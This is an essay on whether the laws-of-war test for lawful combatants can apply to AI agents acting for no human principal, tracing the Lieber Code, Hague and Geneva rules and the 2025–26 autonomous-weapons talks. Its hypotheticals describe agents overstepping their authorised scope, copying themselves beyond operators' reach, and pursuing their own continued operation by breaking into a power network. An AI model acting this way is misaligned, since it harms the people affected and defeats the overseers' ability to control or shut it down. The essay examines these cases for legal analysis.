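# The laws-of-war test for lawful combatants, applied to AI agents that act for no human principal

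## Who may fight in war, and for whom an AI agent acts

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, bind parties in armed conflict and determine, among other things, who may fight. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has usually committed no crime, but a shopkeeper who does the same may be tried for murder, because the shopkeeper has no authority to fight. States agreed on a short list of conditions for fighters outside a regular army: they must serve one side in the war, have a commander who answers for them, show themselves openly, and follow the laws of war. The list reflects an old distinction between the soldier and the brigand, an armed person who fights or plunders without public authority.

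AI agents raise a similar question about whom they act for. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines. Some agents have already done damage that no human ordered, and it may be impossible to say whose agents they were. The test for lawful combatants is one way of distinguishing force used under authority from force used without it. No published work seems to have applied the whole test to agents that act for no human, so applying it here relies largely on analogy rather than settled law.

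### The right to take part in a war

A combatant is a person entitled to take part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, treats the right to take part directly in the fighting as the main feature of the status. The enemy may not punish combatants for lawful acts of war, an immunity called combatant privilege. Combatants can still go to prison for war crimes, such as deliberately shooting prisoners or bombing a hospital.

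The ICRC's *Prisoners of war in contemporary armed conflict* (2022) starts from the rough definition of a prisoner of war as a captured combatant. Captors may hold prisoners of war without any particular procedure until active hostilities end, but may not punish them for having fought. The ICRC explains that the purpose of holding them is to keep them from rejoining the fight.

Suppose a uniformed soldier and a local electrician acting alone each blow up a transformer that feeds an enemy air base. The enemy may detain the soldier until the war ends but may not prosecute the soldier for criminal damage. It may charge the electrician with any applicable offence in its criminal code, because the electrician is an unprivileged belligerent, a person who fights without being entitled to. Lawyers disagree about whether such people remain civilians or fall into a third category. The ICRC rejects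 the third category because it would leave some captives without the protection given to either prisoners of war or civilians. In the ICRC's view, the laws of war do not forbid the electrician to fight, but they do not give the electrician immunity from ordinary criminal law.

### The conditions of Article 4(A)(2)

The treaty that sets out the conditions is the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, usually known as the Third Geneva Convention, which dates from 1949 and came into force in October 1950. Article 4 lists the people who become prisoners of war on capture. Members of a state's armed forces come first, with no written conditions. Article 4(A)(2) then covers members of other militias and volunteer corps, including organised resistance movements. Their group must belong to a party to the conflict, and it must also have or do the following:

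- a commander who answers for the fighters, in the treaty's words "a person responsible for his subordinates";
- a "fixed distinctive sign recognizable at a distance", such as a uniform or an armband;
- "carrying arms openly";
- fighting by the rules, or "in accordance with the laws and customs of war".

These four conditions, together with the requirement of belonging to a party, make up the combatant test.

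Article 4 defines prisoners of war and does not use the word "combatant". Lawyers widely use its conditions to decide who is a combatant too, according to *Combatancy*, an entry in the online cyber-law guide of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. The two groups are not identical, because war correspondents and supply contractors who travel with an army also become prisoners of war under Article 4, and nobody thinks they have a right to fight.

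A militia must meet all of the conditions. One with a responsible commander and a clean record still fails if it has no uniform, and a uniformed, well-led militia fails if it serves no party to the war. After the 1967 war, an Israeli military court said in the Kassem case, which the ICRC reprints, that irregular fighters "must" meet all four conditions before a court can recognise them as lawful combatants.

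The test also applies to the group before it applies to the person. According to the ICRC, if a militia as a whole wears no distinctive sign, a member who wore one on the day of capture does not gain combatant status by it. A fighter who hides among civilians can also lose that status, even if the rest of the unit is in uniform. However, a member of the armed forces who commits war crimes by breaking other laws of war remains a combatant and faces trial for those crimes.

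Article 4(A)(2) arguably also contains an unwritten requirement of organisation, which Arai-Takahashi (2020) identifies in *Thresholds in Flux*. Under this requirement, members must act within a hierarchy and under discipline, and units in the field must report to people above them. The delegates who negotiated the Convention barely discussed it, and courts have added little since, so it remains unclear how much structure a militia needs, even when its fighters are human.

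Later law has loosened some of these conditions and kept others. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, counts as armed forces all organised armed groups that have an internal disciplinary system and are under a command responsible to a party to the conflict. In some situations, such as occupied territory, it excuses fighters from wearing a distinctive sign if they carry their arms openly at certain moments, but they must still have a commander. The only fighters who may do without one are inhabitants of unoccupied territory who take up arms spontaneously as an invader approaches and have had no time to organise. Article 4 requires only that they carry arms openly and respect the laws of war. Outside that emergency, states seem to have been less willing to give up command than any other part of the test.

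### Only in wars between states

Combatant status exists only in international armed conflict, meaning armed conflict between states. Article 2 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* limits most of the treaty to such conflicts and to the occupation of one state's territory by another. Article 3 sets minimum standards for humane treatment and fair trial in civil wars, but it gives nobody the right to fight.

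The ICRC traces this limit to the interests of governments. States have long accepted that enemy soldiers may fight them and go unpunished, because they want the same for their own soldiers. But no government would give up in advance the right to punish its own citizens for rebellion, as combatant status would require. The ICRC observes that if the world had a single government, every war would be a civil war, and nobody could have a right to fight that applied regardless of their cause.

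Combatant privilege is a concession that states make to one another, and it applies only in armed conflict. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network in peacetime would therefore gain no immunity by meeting every condition of the test, and a government hacker who did the same thing would have no privilege either. An analyst can still ask the test's questions about such an incident (who commands the group, whom it serves, and whether it follows the rules), but the answers cannot confer combatant privilege.

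In a war between states, the laws of war would govern the attack. But Article 4 gives its status to "persons", and it is far from obvious that software could be one.

### Agents and principals

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and under whose authority an agent acts. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) takes the idea from the American law of agency, which covers relationships such as that between a client and a broker. Under the standard American definition, an agent works on behalf of a principal, the principal keeps control over the work, and both sides have agreed to the arrangement. Software can agree only in a loose sense. The other two elements, acting on someone's behalf and being under their control, apply to software more easily, and either can be present without the other.

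Kolt distinguishes AI agents from the language models inside them. A language model produces text on request, while an agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out with a web browser or other software, under only limited human oversight. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should come back for permission or whether it may pass work to other agents. The agent can therefore exceed its authority without disobeying an explicit order.

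*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent more widely, as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The definition includes drones, autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention), and agents created by other agents, including copies. Copies matter here because an agent created by another agent may never have taken an instruction from a human.

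Blycha and colleagues also point to a practical obstacle, which they call the legal attribution gap. The technical protocols now in use can show that an agent exists and that it had permission to enter a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for the agent or under what legal authority it acted.

### Four meanings of "no principal"

People who say that an agent acted for nobody may mean any of four situations. As a hypothetical example, an agent breaks into a power company's control network and blacks out a town.

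The agent may have acted outside its principal's instructions. Suppose the power company hired a security firm, whose agent had orders to test only the customer website. The agent found a password on the website's server, used it to enter the control network and tripped the breakers. The security firm is still the agent's principal, because it set the agent to work, can switch it off and will have to answer to the power company for what happened.

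The principal may also be hidden. For example, a foreign intelligence service might order the blackout and rent the agent's servers through a string of shell companies. The power company's investigators would find the agent's code but not the name of its principal, even though the agent was doing exactly what its principal wanted.

A principal can also disappear. A trader working alone sets the agent to buy and sell electricity contracts and pay for its own servers out of the profits, then dies. Two years later the agent breaks into the power company to read its demand forecasts and accidentally trips the breakers, and nobody is left to call it off. The idea of a self-funding system that outlives its owner comes from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show how a search for the responsible person can find nobody. An agent can also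 lose its principal when a company dissolves, or when the agent copies itself to machines that its operator cannot reach. The trader's heirs may legally own the software, but they are not directing it until they learn of it and take charge.

Finally, someone may have set the agent up to act for itself. A programmer gave it some money, the means to copy itself and the standing goal of staying in operation, then deleted every password that would let anyone direct it. The agent breaks into the power company to divert electricity to the data centre where it runs, causing a blackout in the town. The programmer may well be guilty of something for releasing the agent, but is not its principal under the agency-law definition, because the agent does not act on the programmer's behalf or under the programmer's control.

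An ownerless agent never had a human principal or has lost the one it had, so only the dead trader's agent and the agent set up to act for itself are ownerless. Leibo and colleagues group such agents with systems whose owner cannot be identified, which is sensible for their purpose of giving an agent's victims something to sue. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner stays out of reach. Whether the owner is hiding or does not exist hardly matters for that remedy, but it matters a great deal for the combatant test, because an agent with a hidden principal may belong to a state, while the dead trader's agent belongs to nobody.

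On the morning after the blackout, the power company could not tell whether the agent worked for a foreign service or for no one, because both kinds of agent may leave the same traces. When a captured human fighter's status is uncertain, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention gives the fighter the protection of a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal decides. No such tribunal exists for AI agents, and it is not clear what protecting one in the meantime would mean.

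The combatant test should class the security firm's agent and the intelligence service's agent as acting under human authority, however badly the humans used that authority, and the two ownerless agents as acting without it. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the intelligence service's agent wears no sign and carries nothing openly, and so fails the test despite having a government behind it. It is also unclear what the sorting would be for. Captors use the test to decide which human fighters they may put on trial for fighting. With AI agents, it would have to settle something else, such as which person or state is responsible for the damage, or whether anyone who finds the agent may shut it down.

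## How the law came to separate soldiers from brigands

Armies distinguished soldiers from bandits long before any treaty set criteria for doing so. According to the historian Peter Holquist, the criteria were written down only between the mid-nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly through conferences in Brussels and The Hague. But much of the groundwork came from the American Civil War, when generals had to decide which captives they could shoot.

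### Halleck's question

In April 1862 the Confederacy passed the Partisan Ranger Act, which authorised units to fight apart from its main armies. Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) explains that the act was meant to make irregular fighters count as soldiers, whom the Union could not treat as common criminals if it caught them. Many of these men fought only part of the time, destroying bridges and attacking supply trains before going home, and some had no authority from any government. Henry Halleck, the Union general in Missouri, had ordered the execution of guerrillas in December 1861, and the Confederate government warned that it would kill a Union prisoner for each one executed.

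Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Lieber Code and the law of war in the Civil War* describes how a Northern court sentenced an officer of a Confederate privateer, a private warship with a government licence, to death as a pirate. In response, the Confederacy put a captured colonel of the New York militia on death row in Virginia. After almost three months of negotiation, the Lincoln administration agreed to treat privateers as prisoners of war, although it still denied that the Confederacy was a lawful government.

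On 6 August 1862 Halleck, by then the Union's general-in-chief, wrote to Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born professor in New York. Halleck complained that the Confederates claimed the right to send men "in the garb of peaceful citizens" to ambush troops and burn houses, and wanted these men treated as ordinary prisoners if captured. Lieber answered in *Guerrilla parties considered with reference to the laws and usages of war* (1862). Halleck liked the essay enough to order 5,000 copies for the army.

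### Partisans, free corps, guerrillas and brigands

Lieber began with definitions because he found that earlier writers had rarely discussed armed parties with loose or no ties to an army, and that people used "guerrilla" for very different things.

A partisan, in Lieber's usage, belongs to a corps that operates away from the main army, usually against the enemy's supply lines and communications. The partisan is still "part and parcel of the army" and has a soldier's protection. A free corps is a group of volunteers outside the regular army, raised by a private person with the government's permission. Free corps had a reputation for pillage, but Lieber saw nothing inherently lawless in them, and members of those that fought Napoleon in Germany were generally treated as prisoners of war.

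As Lieber describes it, a guerrilla party forms on its own or at the call of a single individual. The army does not pay it, feed it or direct its movements, and its members can disperse and reassemble at any time.

In military language a brigand was originally a soldier who left his troop to rob. Lieber reports that the word also came to mean anyone who attacks the enemy "without or against the authority of his own government", even if he does not intend to plunder. His example is Major von Schill, who in 1809 led a regiment of Prussian hussars against the French without orders, hoping to start a rising in northern Germany. Schill died in battle. By Lieber's account, a French court-martial declared twelve of his captured officers prisoners of war, but Napoleon quashed the finding, ordered a new court-martial and had all twelve shot as brigands. Lieber had a low opinion of Napoleon as a legal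 authority and cited the case only to show what the word meant.

Schill's regiment was a regular unit with a commander, and lacked only Prussia's permission to attack. It is a fair analogy for the security firm's agent that strayed into the power company's control network. Both acted without authority, but both still had a principal, because Prussia had a king and the firm could switch its agent off. Modern law would probably protect Schill's officers, because Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention covers members of a state's armed forces whether or not anyone ordered the particular attack.

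Lieber did not think government authority settled every case. A government might call on its people to "infest the bushes" and kill enemy soldiers, but in his view its proclamation would not protect a lone armed prowler who did so. Other fighters deserved protection even if nobody could show that they had authority. Lieber recognised that a captor often cannot tell at once whether guerrillas helping the enemy's main army have their government's permission. If they fought fairly and in the open, he proposed, the captor should treat them as partisans and leave the question of their origin "unexamined", unless it could prove specific crimes against them, such as killing prisoners. He refused this benefit of the doubt to small bands near the lines, because their size forced them to pose as civilians between fights.

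The power company had the same difficulty after its blackout. Lieber's solution was to judge fighters by their visible conduct, because a captor could not check their authority. That seems a poor fit for software that breaks into networks. A state's agent and an ownerless one would both work by stealth, and Lieber denied small bands the benefit of the doubt because of their stealth.

### Why discipline and prisoners mattered

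Much of Lieber's case against guerrilla parties concerns how they treated prisoners. A band on the move has nowhere to keep captives, so it tends to kill them, and the other side then kills the band's members when it catches them. Lieber thought that this barbarity grew worse the longer it went on, and that guerrilla leaders could do little to stop it because they depended entirely on the band's goodwill and so could not punish its members. Without an army's supplies, the men could also feed themselves only by pillage.

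Lieber drew most of his evidence from Spain. The Spanish bands that fought Napoleon plundered their own countrymen, and Lieber judged that they helped their cause only to the degree that they became disciplined. When the forces of two of their leaders, Mina and Empecinado, had grown to 20,000 men or more, Mina made a treaty with the French. By Lieber's account, certain French goods could pass through the lines, and Mina collected duties on them at a tariff agreed with the French. In a later Spanish civil war, Mina's men and their opponents massacred each other's prisoners until the two sides signed a treaty to stop.

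These stories suggest two purposes for separating soldiers from brigands, though Lieber did not distinguish between them. First, an army wants a human on the other side who answers for the violence and can make an agreement, keep it and punish the men who break it. The French could deal with Mina because he could make thousands of armed men respect a tariff. Second, an army wants enemy fighters to have a reason to obey the law. A guerrilla who expects a prison camp if captured has a good deal more to lose by murdering prisoners than one who expects to hang.

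In a human army the two purposes are usually served together, because the officer who answers for the troops also makes them behave. But one can be served without the other. A lone saboteur who hopes for decent treatment may take care to spare civilians, although nobody answers for him. A warlord may control every fighter in a band, and so answer for all of them, while the enemy's policy of shooting captives leaves the band with no incentive to show mercy.

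Lieber's remarks on uniforms have more to do with deception. He quotes Theodore Woolsey, an American writer on international law, who complained that guerrillas "put on and off with ease the character of a soldier". An invading army that leaves peaceful citizens alone needs some assurance that they will stay peaceful. A distinctive sign and openly carried arms give it that assurance, because they make it harder for a fighter to gain a civilian's safety by posing as one. Lieber was not rigid about clothing, however. He noted that the Confederates captured at Fort Donelson wore ordinary country dress and that the Union still treated them as prisoners of war. He objected to fighters who went without a uniform in order to slip through the lines.

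### The Lieber Code of 1863

In December 1862 Halleck had the War Department appoint Lieber and four generals to a board on military law, and the generals left the laws of war to Lieber. President Lincoln approved the resulting *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States* (1863, reprinted by the ICRC), known as the Lieber Code. Its 157 articles bound only Union forces.

Article 57 contains the central idea, that once a sovereign government has armed a man and he has taken the soldier's oath of fidelity, he is a belligerent, and his killings are public acts rather than "individual crimes or offenses". The article also forbids any belligerent to refuse this treatment to enemies of a certain "class, color, or condition" whom the other side has properly organised as soldiers. The Union was then recruiting Black regiments, and Essential Civil War Curriculum recounts that the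 Confederacy treated captured Black soldiers as escaped slaves. Under Article 57, a fighter's status depended on who had armed him, not on his captor's opinion of him.

Other articles each serve one of the two purposes. Under Article 59 of the Lieber Code, a prisoner of war remains answerable for crimes against the captor's army or people if "his own authorities" have not already punished him. Lieber thus assumed that a soldier had authorities who might punish him. Article 62 gives troops a reason to spare enemies who surrender, because troops known to give no quarter, meaning that they kill those who surrender, "receive none". The penalty fell on the whole body of troops, including men who had never harmed a prisoner, and modern law forbids it.

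Articles 81 and 82 condense the essay on guerrillas. Article 81 gives uniformed partisans all the privileges of prisoners of war. Article 82 denies those privileges to men who raid "without commission", are not part of the organised army, do not share continuously in the war, and return home between raids to pass as civilians. Captors were to treat them "summarily as highway robbers or pirates".

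It is unclear whether a band had to show all of these marks or only some. Emerging Civil War treats part-time fighting as the key feature and concludes that the article put even Mosby's Rangers, perhaps the best-known Confederate partisans, at risk. But the article joins its conditions with "and", so it can also be read as sparing a band that held a government commission. The choice would matter for an ownerless AI agent, which has no commission and no army but may run for months without a break and has no peaceful occupation to return to. If a band had to show all the marks, such an agent would not match Lieber's description of a robber band, even though it acted for nobody.

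The Code was harshest on people under occupation. Under Article 51, people who rose in an authorised mass levy as an invader approached became prisoners of war if captured. Under Article 85, those who rose after the occupation had begun could "suffer death" even if their expelled government had called on them to rise, so acting for a genuine principal did not protect them. The rule suited the Union, whose armies were occupying parts of the South and wanted quiet behind their lines. Emerging Civil War points out that another provision, Article 82, appeared to endorse summary execution for enslaved people who took up arms against their enslavers.

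### Brussels, 1874

In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, French irregulars known as francs-tireurs attacked German troops and supply lines, and the Germans shot many of those they caught. Tsar Alexander II of Russia later called a conference to settle the rules of war. Delegates of 15 European states met in Brussels on 27 July 1874 and adopted the Russian draft with minor alterations, according to lagen.nu's *Brussels Declaration, 1874*.

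The modern combatant test descends directly from Article 9 of the Declaration, which the University of Minnesota's Human Rights Library reproduces. The article extends "the laws, rights, and duties of war" to militia and volunteer corps that meet four conditions, in almost the same words as Article 4(A)(2) uses today. All four concern how a group organises itself and fights. The article does not mention a government commission or an oath, and it does not expressly require the group to belong to a party to the war. In that respect it was less strict than Lieber's Code, although the delegates may have assumed that a volunteer corps fought for a state.

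Small states wanted a broad test for lawful combatants. The Lieber Institute's *The 1892 Conferences on the Law of War published by Antoine Pillet* explains that Belgium and Switzerland had small armies and expected to need volunteers in an invasion, and that Article 9 allowed for this. States with large armies had more reason to fear armed civilians behind their lines. In October 1874, the Spectator reported on a "tricky proposal" to make it treason for people in an occupied district to take up arms, and said the conference had modified it "till it meant nothing". Article 10 protected people who rose spontaneously against an approaching invader, but the Declaration did not settle whether people had a right to resist an established occupation.

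Britain was wary of the Brussels conference. In instructions printed in The London Gazette's *Correspondence respecting the Conference at Brussels on the Rules of Military Warfare* (1874), the foreign secretary, Lord Derby, told the British delegate that the government would not discuss general principles of international law or take on new obligations. Some governments would not accept the conference's Declaration as binding, and it never came into force.

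Historians disagree about what the governments wanted. Benvenisti and Lustig, in *Beyond the 'Sham' Critique and the Narrative of Humanitarianism*, argue that governments used the law to regain control over war from their own citizens. One aim was to restrain nationalist fighters who refused to accept their government's surrender, as happened twice in the Franco-Prussian War. Jochen von Bernstorff replies that most of the interests at Brussels were military or diplomatic and had little to do with rebellion at home. Benvenisti and Lustig answer that struggles inside each state shaped its foreign policy.

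The rules on armistices lend their view some support. Article 51 of the Brussels Declaration lets one party denounce an armistice if the other breaks it. Under Article 52, if individuals break it "on their own initiative", the injured side may only demand their punishment or, if necessary, compensation. This keeps a stray shot from restarting a war, but it depends on a government that can find and deal with the culprits. If the dead trader's agent attacked during an armistice, the injured side would have no one to send its demand to. But governments bent on a monopoly of force would surely have required a commission in Article 9, and they did not.

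### The Hague, 1899 and 1907

The states that met at The Hague in 1899 knew they were completing the work of the Brussels Conference, held twenty-five years earlier. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's copy of the *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land* refers to that conference, and Davis found in *Working Memoranda* that many of the Brussels articles passed into the new rules without substantial change. These included the four conditions, which became Article 1 of the Hague Regulations. Article 2 again protected people who joined a spontaneous rising. A second conference in 1907 kept both articles but added a requirement that those people carry their arms openly.

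The delegates argued again over occupied territory. Belgium did not want to sign rules that seemed to concede rights to an invader in advance, and Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, proposed a clause to preserve the population's right to resist. Germany objected. Friedrich Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, broke the deadlock with a declaration that went into the preamble. It kept populations and belligerents under the protection of international law in cases that the Regulations did not cover. That law drew on custom, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. The preamble applies the declaration especially to Articles 1 and 2.

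The compromise did not give resistance fighters the status of combatants, but it weakened the old assumption that anyone who failed the test was an outlaw. Lieber had held that captured fighters should be treated either as soldiers or as robbers, but after 1899 one could at least argue for something in between.

### Resistance movements and liberation wars

The Hague rules gave resistance movements little protection in the Second World War. German forces executed captured partisans across occupied Europe. In the Hostages trial of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German generals of crimes in the Balkans. But it held that many of the partisans there had not met the Hague conditions, and that killing them after capture was therefore not a crime.

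Governments rewrote the rule in 1949. Article 4(A)(2) of the Third Geneva Convention explicitly covers organised resistance movements and applies "even if this territory is occupied", which reversed the position of Lieber's Code. Countries that had lived under occupation had an obvious interest in the change. States that might one day be occupiers wanted safeguards, and the four conditions stayed. An earlier draft, which an international Red Cross conference in Stockholm approved in 1948, would also have required a movement to notify the occupying power that it had joined the war, through its commander, its government or another party to the conflict. The final text dropped this requirement, but the draft shows how much the drafters wanted an occupying power to know whom it was fighting.

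The 1949 text also expressly required the group to belong to a party to the conflict. A resistance movement could now qualify under occupation, but a private army could no longer qualify at all, however well run. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Guerrillas and the Laws of War* (1963) likewise distinguishes guerrilla forces that serve as instruments of a recognised belligerent from bandits who exploit the disorder of war, and it counts bandits as criminals even when they attack only one side. By the same reasoning, an ownerless AI agent that damaged only one country's power stations would not count as acting for that country's enemy.

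Additional Protocol I made the last major revision in 1977, after two decades of wars against colonial rule. Newly independent states wanted protection for liberation fighters, who could seldom wear uniforms and survive. Israel voted against the article that relaxed the rules on how fighters must visibly identify themselves, and the United States has never ratified the Protocol. In 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that the Protocol would give irregular forces combatant status even when they failed to distinguish themselves from civilians.

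Article 43 of the Protocol states both of the old purposes more directly than any earlier text. It requires a command that answers for the fighters and an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. It applies even if the enemy does not recognize the party's government, a position Lincoln had reached in practice with the privateers.

Under Article 44, fighters generally keep their combatant status even if they commit war crimes, but they lose it if they fail to carry their arms openly when the Protocol requires it. If the test could apply to a group of AI agents at all, one agent's breach would therefore not decide whether the group qualified. It would be harder for the group to have the command that Article 43 requires and a party to the conflict to which that command answers.

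## Whether a machine can be a combatant or act on its own responsibility

One could object that an AI agent is a thing, and that asking whether it is a lawful combatant makes no more sense than asking whether a rifle is. Every version of the combatant test, from the Lieber Code to Additional Protocol I, classifies people, and the commander required by Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention must also be a person. Prisoners of war have a right to food, medical care, letters from home and release when the fighting ends, none of which would be useful to software. Combatant privilege would not be useful to an AI agent either, since no court could try it for murder.

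This objection is very hard to answer as a reading of the treaty. But the test can also be used more loosely, as a set of questions for deciding whether anybody authorised an act of force, and the objection may not undermine that use.

### Weapon or combatant

Lawyers first took up the question with armed drones and robots in mind. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, placed such machines between the legal categories of weapon and combatant. In Liu's account, every earlier weapon, from the arrow to the ballistic missile, was an inert tool used by humans, but an autonomous weapon system can sift information and then make, or heavily influence, the decision to use force. Liu objects that the machine takes over a decision that only humans used to make, not simply that it can kill on its own, since a landmine does that too.

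Liu also doubts the label "weapon" because a drone only carries the missiles that do the damage. That reason seems weak, since a crewed bomber also carries bombs and nobody thinks the aircraft is a combatant. The argument therefore has to rest entirely on autonomy.

The German military manual, which Liu quotes, describes combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities, meaning that they have an indispensable function in the use of a weapon or weapon system. Liu points out that without the word "persons", this description would fit an AI agent that flies a drone and releases its missiles, but declines to treat machines as combatants because doing so would have profound implications for the laws of war. Liu also thinks the protections that combatants enjoy imply that the category excludes machines.

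The ICRC takes a simpler position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), which classes these systems as weapons and counts even a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon. The humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Because a commander may not know what the system will strike, they must assess beforehand every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. This partly answers Liu, because a human still makes the decision, though earlier and about a range of possible strikes instead of a single one.

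But the ICRC's answer depends on a human commander. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system begins with a human activating the weapon, and the duties fall on the people who use it. The trader did activate the agent, but only to buy and sell electricity contracts, and had been dead for two years when it tripped the power company's breakers. The agent may be neither a combatant nor a weapon. A U.S. Defense Department working group, which Liu cites, defines weapons as devices with "an intended effect" of injuring people or damaging property, and nobody intended the trading agent to damage anything.

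Abandoned landmines are probably the closest thing in existing law to a weapon with no owner. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, member states must clear them from land they control, whoever laid them. States agreed to this rule without first deciding whether a mine is a lawful combatant. The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a mine, can copy itself and move to new systems.

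### The talks in Geneva

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a running draft of possible rules kept by a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS. The version of 18 December 2025 says that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also says that people and states remain answerable for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

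The draft's practical measures fit that principle. States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time.

These rules suit a weapon that an army sends out. The rule against transferring responsibility stops a commander from blaming the robot, but in the dead trader's case there is no commander. States must also take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations relating to these weapons "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". The words about territory could perhaps cover a system that has no operator, but only someone who has obligations can violate them, and under the same draft a machine has none. Read strictly, an ownerless system could destroy a hospital without anybody violating the laws of war, unless some person or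 state had failed in a duty to prevent it.

The draft was also provisional. Its opening lines state that no part has reached consensus until every part has, and that the wording does not prejudge the nature of any eventual instrument. The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, which superseded the draft. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the doubt has some basis. According to a UN transcript, Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements did not create new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judging the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty even though it did not reflect all the group's progress.

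The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference decides by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented such a mandate. The 128 states parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reprints a Swiss foreign ministry statement welcoming a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

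The December 2025 wording on machines is therefore evidence of what governments were prepared to accept in a draft, but it does not bind them. According to Jurist, the November deadlock was over whether the existing laws of war regulate autonomous weapons well enough. Russia held that those laws already govern such weapons, and a majority of governments replied that the laws were not designed for automated targeting. Neither position depends on a machine having duties of its own, so the deadlock should not be read as doubt about the December wording.

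### Obligations that only humans can carry out

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a Harvard Law School paper, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) argue that only humans can carry out the obligations that the laws of war place on states, which would be a reason to leave machines out. A state is a legal entity and cannot act by itself, so it acts through people. When lawyers worked out the rules on state conduct, no state could physically act in any other way, and Lewis and Sweeney know of no later rule in the law of armed conflict that gives artificial agents the legal capacity to act for a state. They add that the people carrying out an obligation must do the thinking it demands, which they call exercising cognitive agency.

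The rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On this argument, an officer who consults software before a strike may still be carrying out the rule, provided the officer does the weighing. If the state left the whole assessment to an AI system, with no human behind the result, it would not have performed its obligation even if the system's answer was correct. Lewis and Sweeney do not set a general limit on how far the officer may rely on the software.

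They put the claim cautiously, with "arguably" at nearly every step, and acknowledge that it rests on a premise that may no longer hold. States once had no choice but to act through humans, but this does not prove that the law now forbids anything else. States could presumably change the rule by treaty, but the strong emphasis on human judgement and control in the December 2025 draft suggests that they do not want to.

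The argument concerns states, but one can extend it to the combatant test, which requires fighters to respect the laws of war. Suppose an ownerless agent spends a war disabling military radars and never touches a hospital. Its conduct would match the rules, but that does not show that it followed them. A river that floods a barracks and spares the town, for example, has not followed the rule against attacking civilians. An agent that can read the rules and take them into account is much less like a river, but this difference has no legal effect if only humans can carry out the obligations.

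A captor may not care why an agent behaved as the law requires. Lieber was prepared to judge guerrillas by their visible conduct when he could not establish their authority, and a town is better off if its hospital still has power, whatever the explanation. So Lewis and Sweeney's argument is a good reason to deny that the agent has complied with the law, but the agent's behavior still matters.

### A robot medic and a law for software

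In *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2020), the lawyers Grimal and Pollard ask whether the concept of a civilian should include only humans. In their example, a robot medic in a city battle fires back at an attacker to protect its patient. Human civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is connected to the hostilities between the parties. Grimal and Pollard would apply the same assessment to robots and add a "Turing-like test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human.

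They worry that soldiers who follow the present guidance may have to give a civilian object, such as the robot, more protection than a human combatant gets. The law may not need a new category to avoid this. The ICRC recognises in its position paper that objects can become military objectives through their use, and a robot that is shooting at soldiers would seem to qualify. Grimal and Pollard also discuss only physical robots, not software, so their discussion would not cover any of the agents that might have blacked out the town.

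Like the electrician who blew up the transformer, a robot that counted as taking part in hostilities would become a lawful target without gaining any right to fight. Grimal and Pollard make a good case that soldiers may struggle to apply the distinction between persons and objects in battle, but this falls far short of showing that a machine could have combatant privilege.

O'Keefe et al. (2025) want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. They concede that AI agents currently have no legal duties, because the law imposes duties on persons and agents are not persons. They propose imposing duties on agents directly, without making them legal persons. They admit that this would significantly change the kinds of thing the law recognises, but compare it to the invention of the corporation as a legal person. They also think it is practical, because leading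 AI systems can already read laws and reason about them.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spain's "entities without legal personality". Spanish tax law can treat an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer, although it is not a person. This closely resembles the case of the dead trader's agent, but an inheritance contains property that the tax office can seize, and there is usually someone to administer it.

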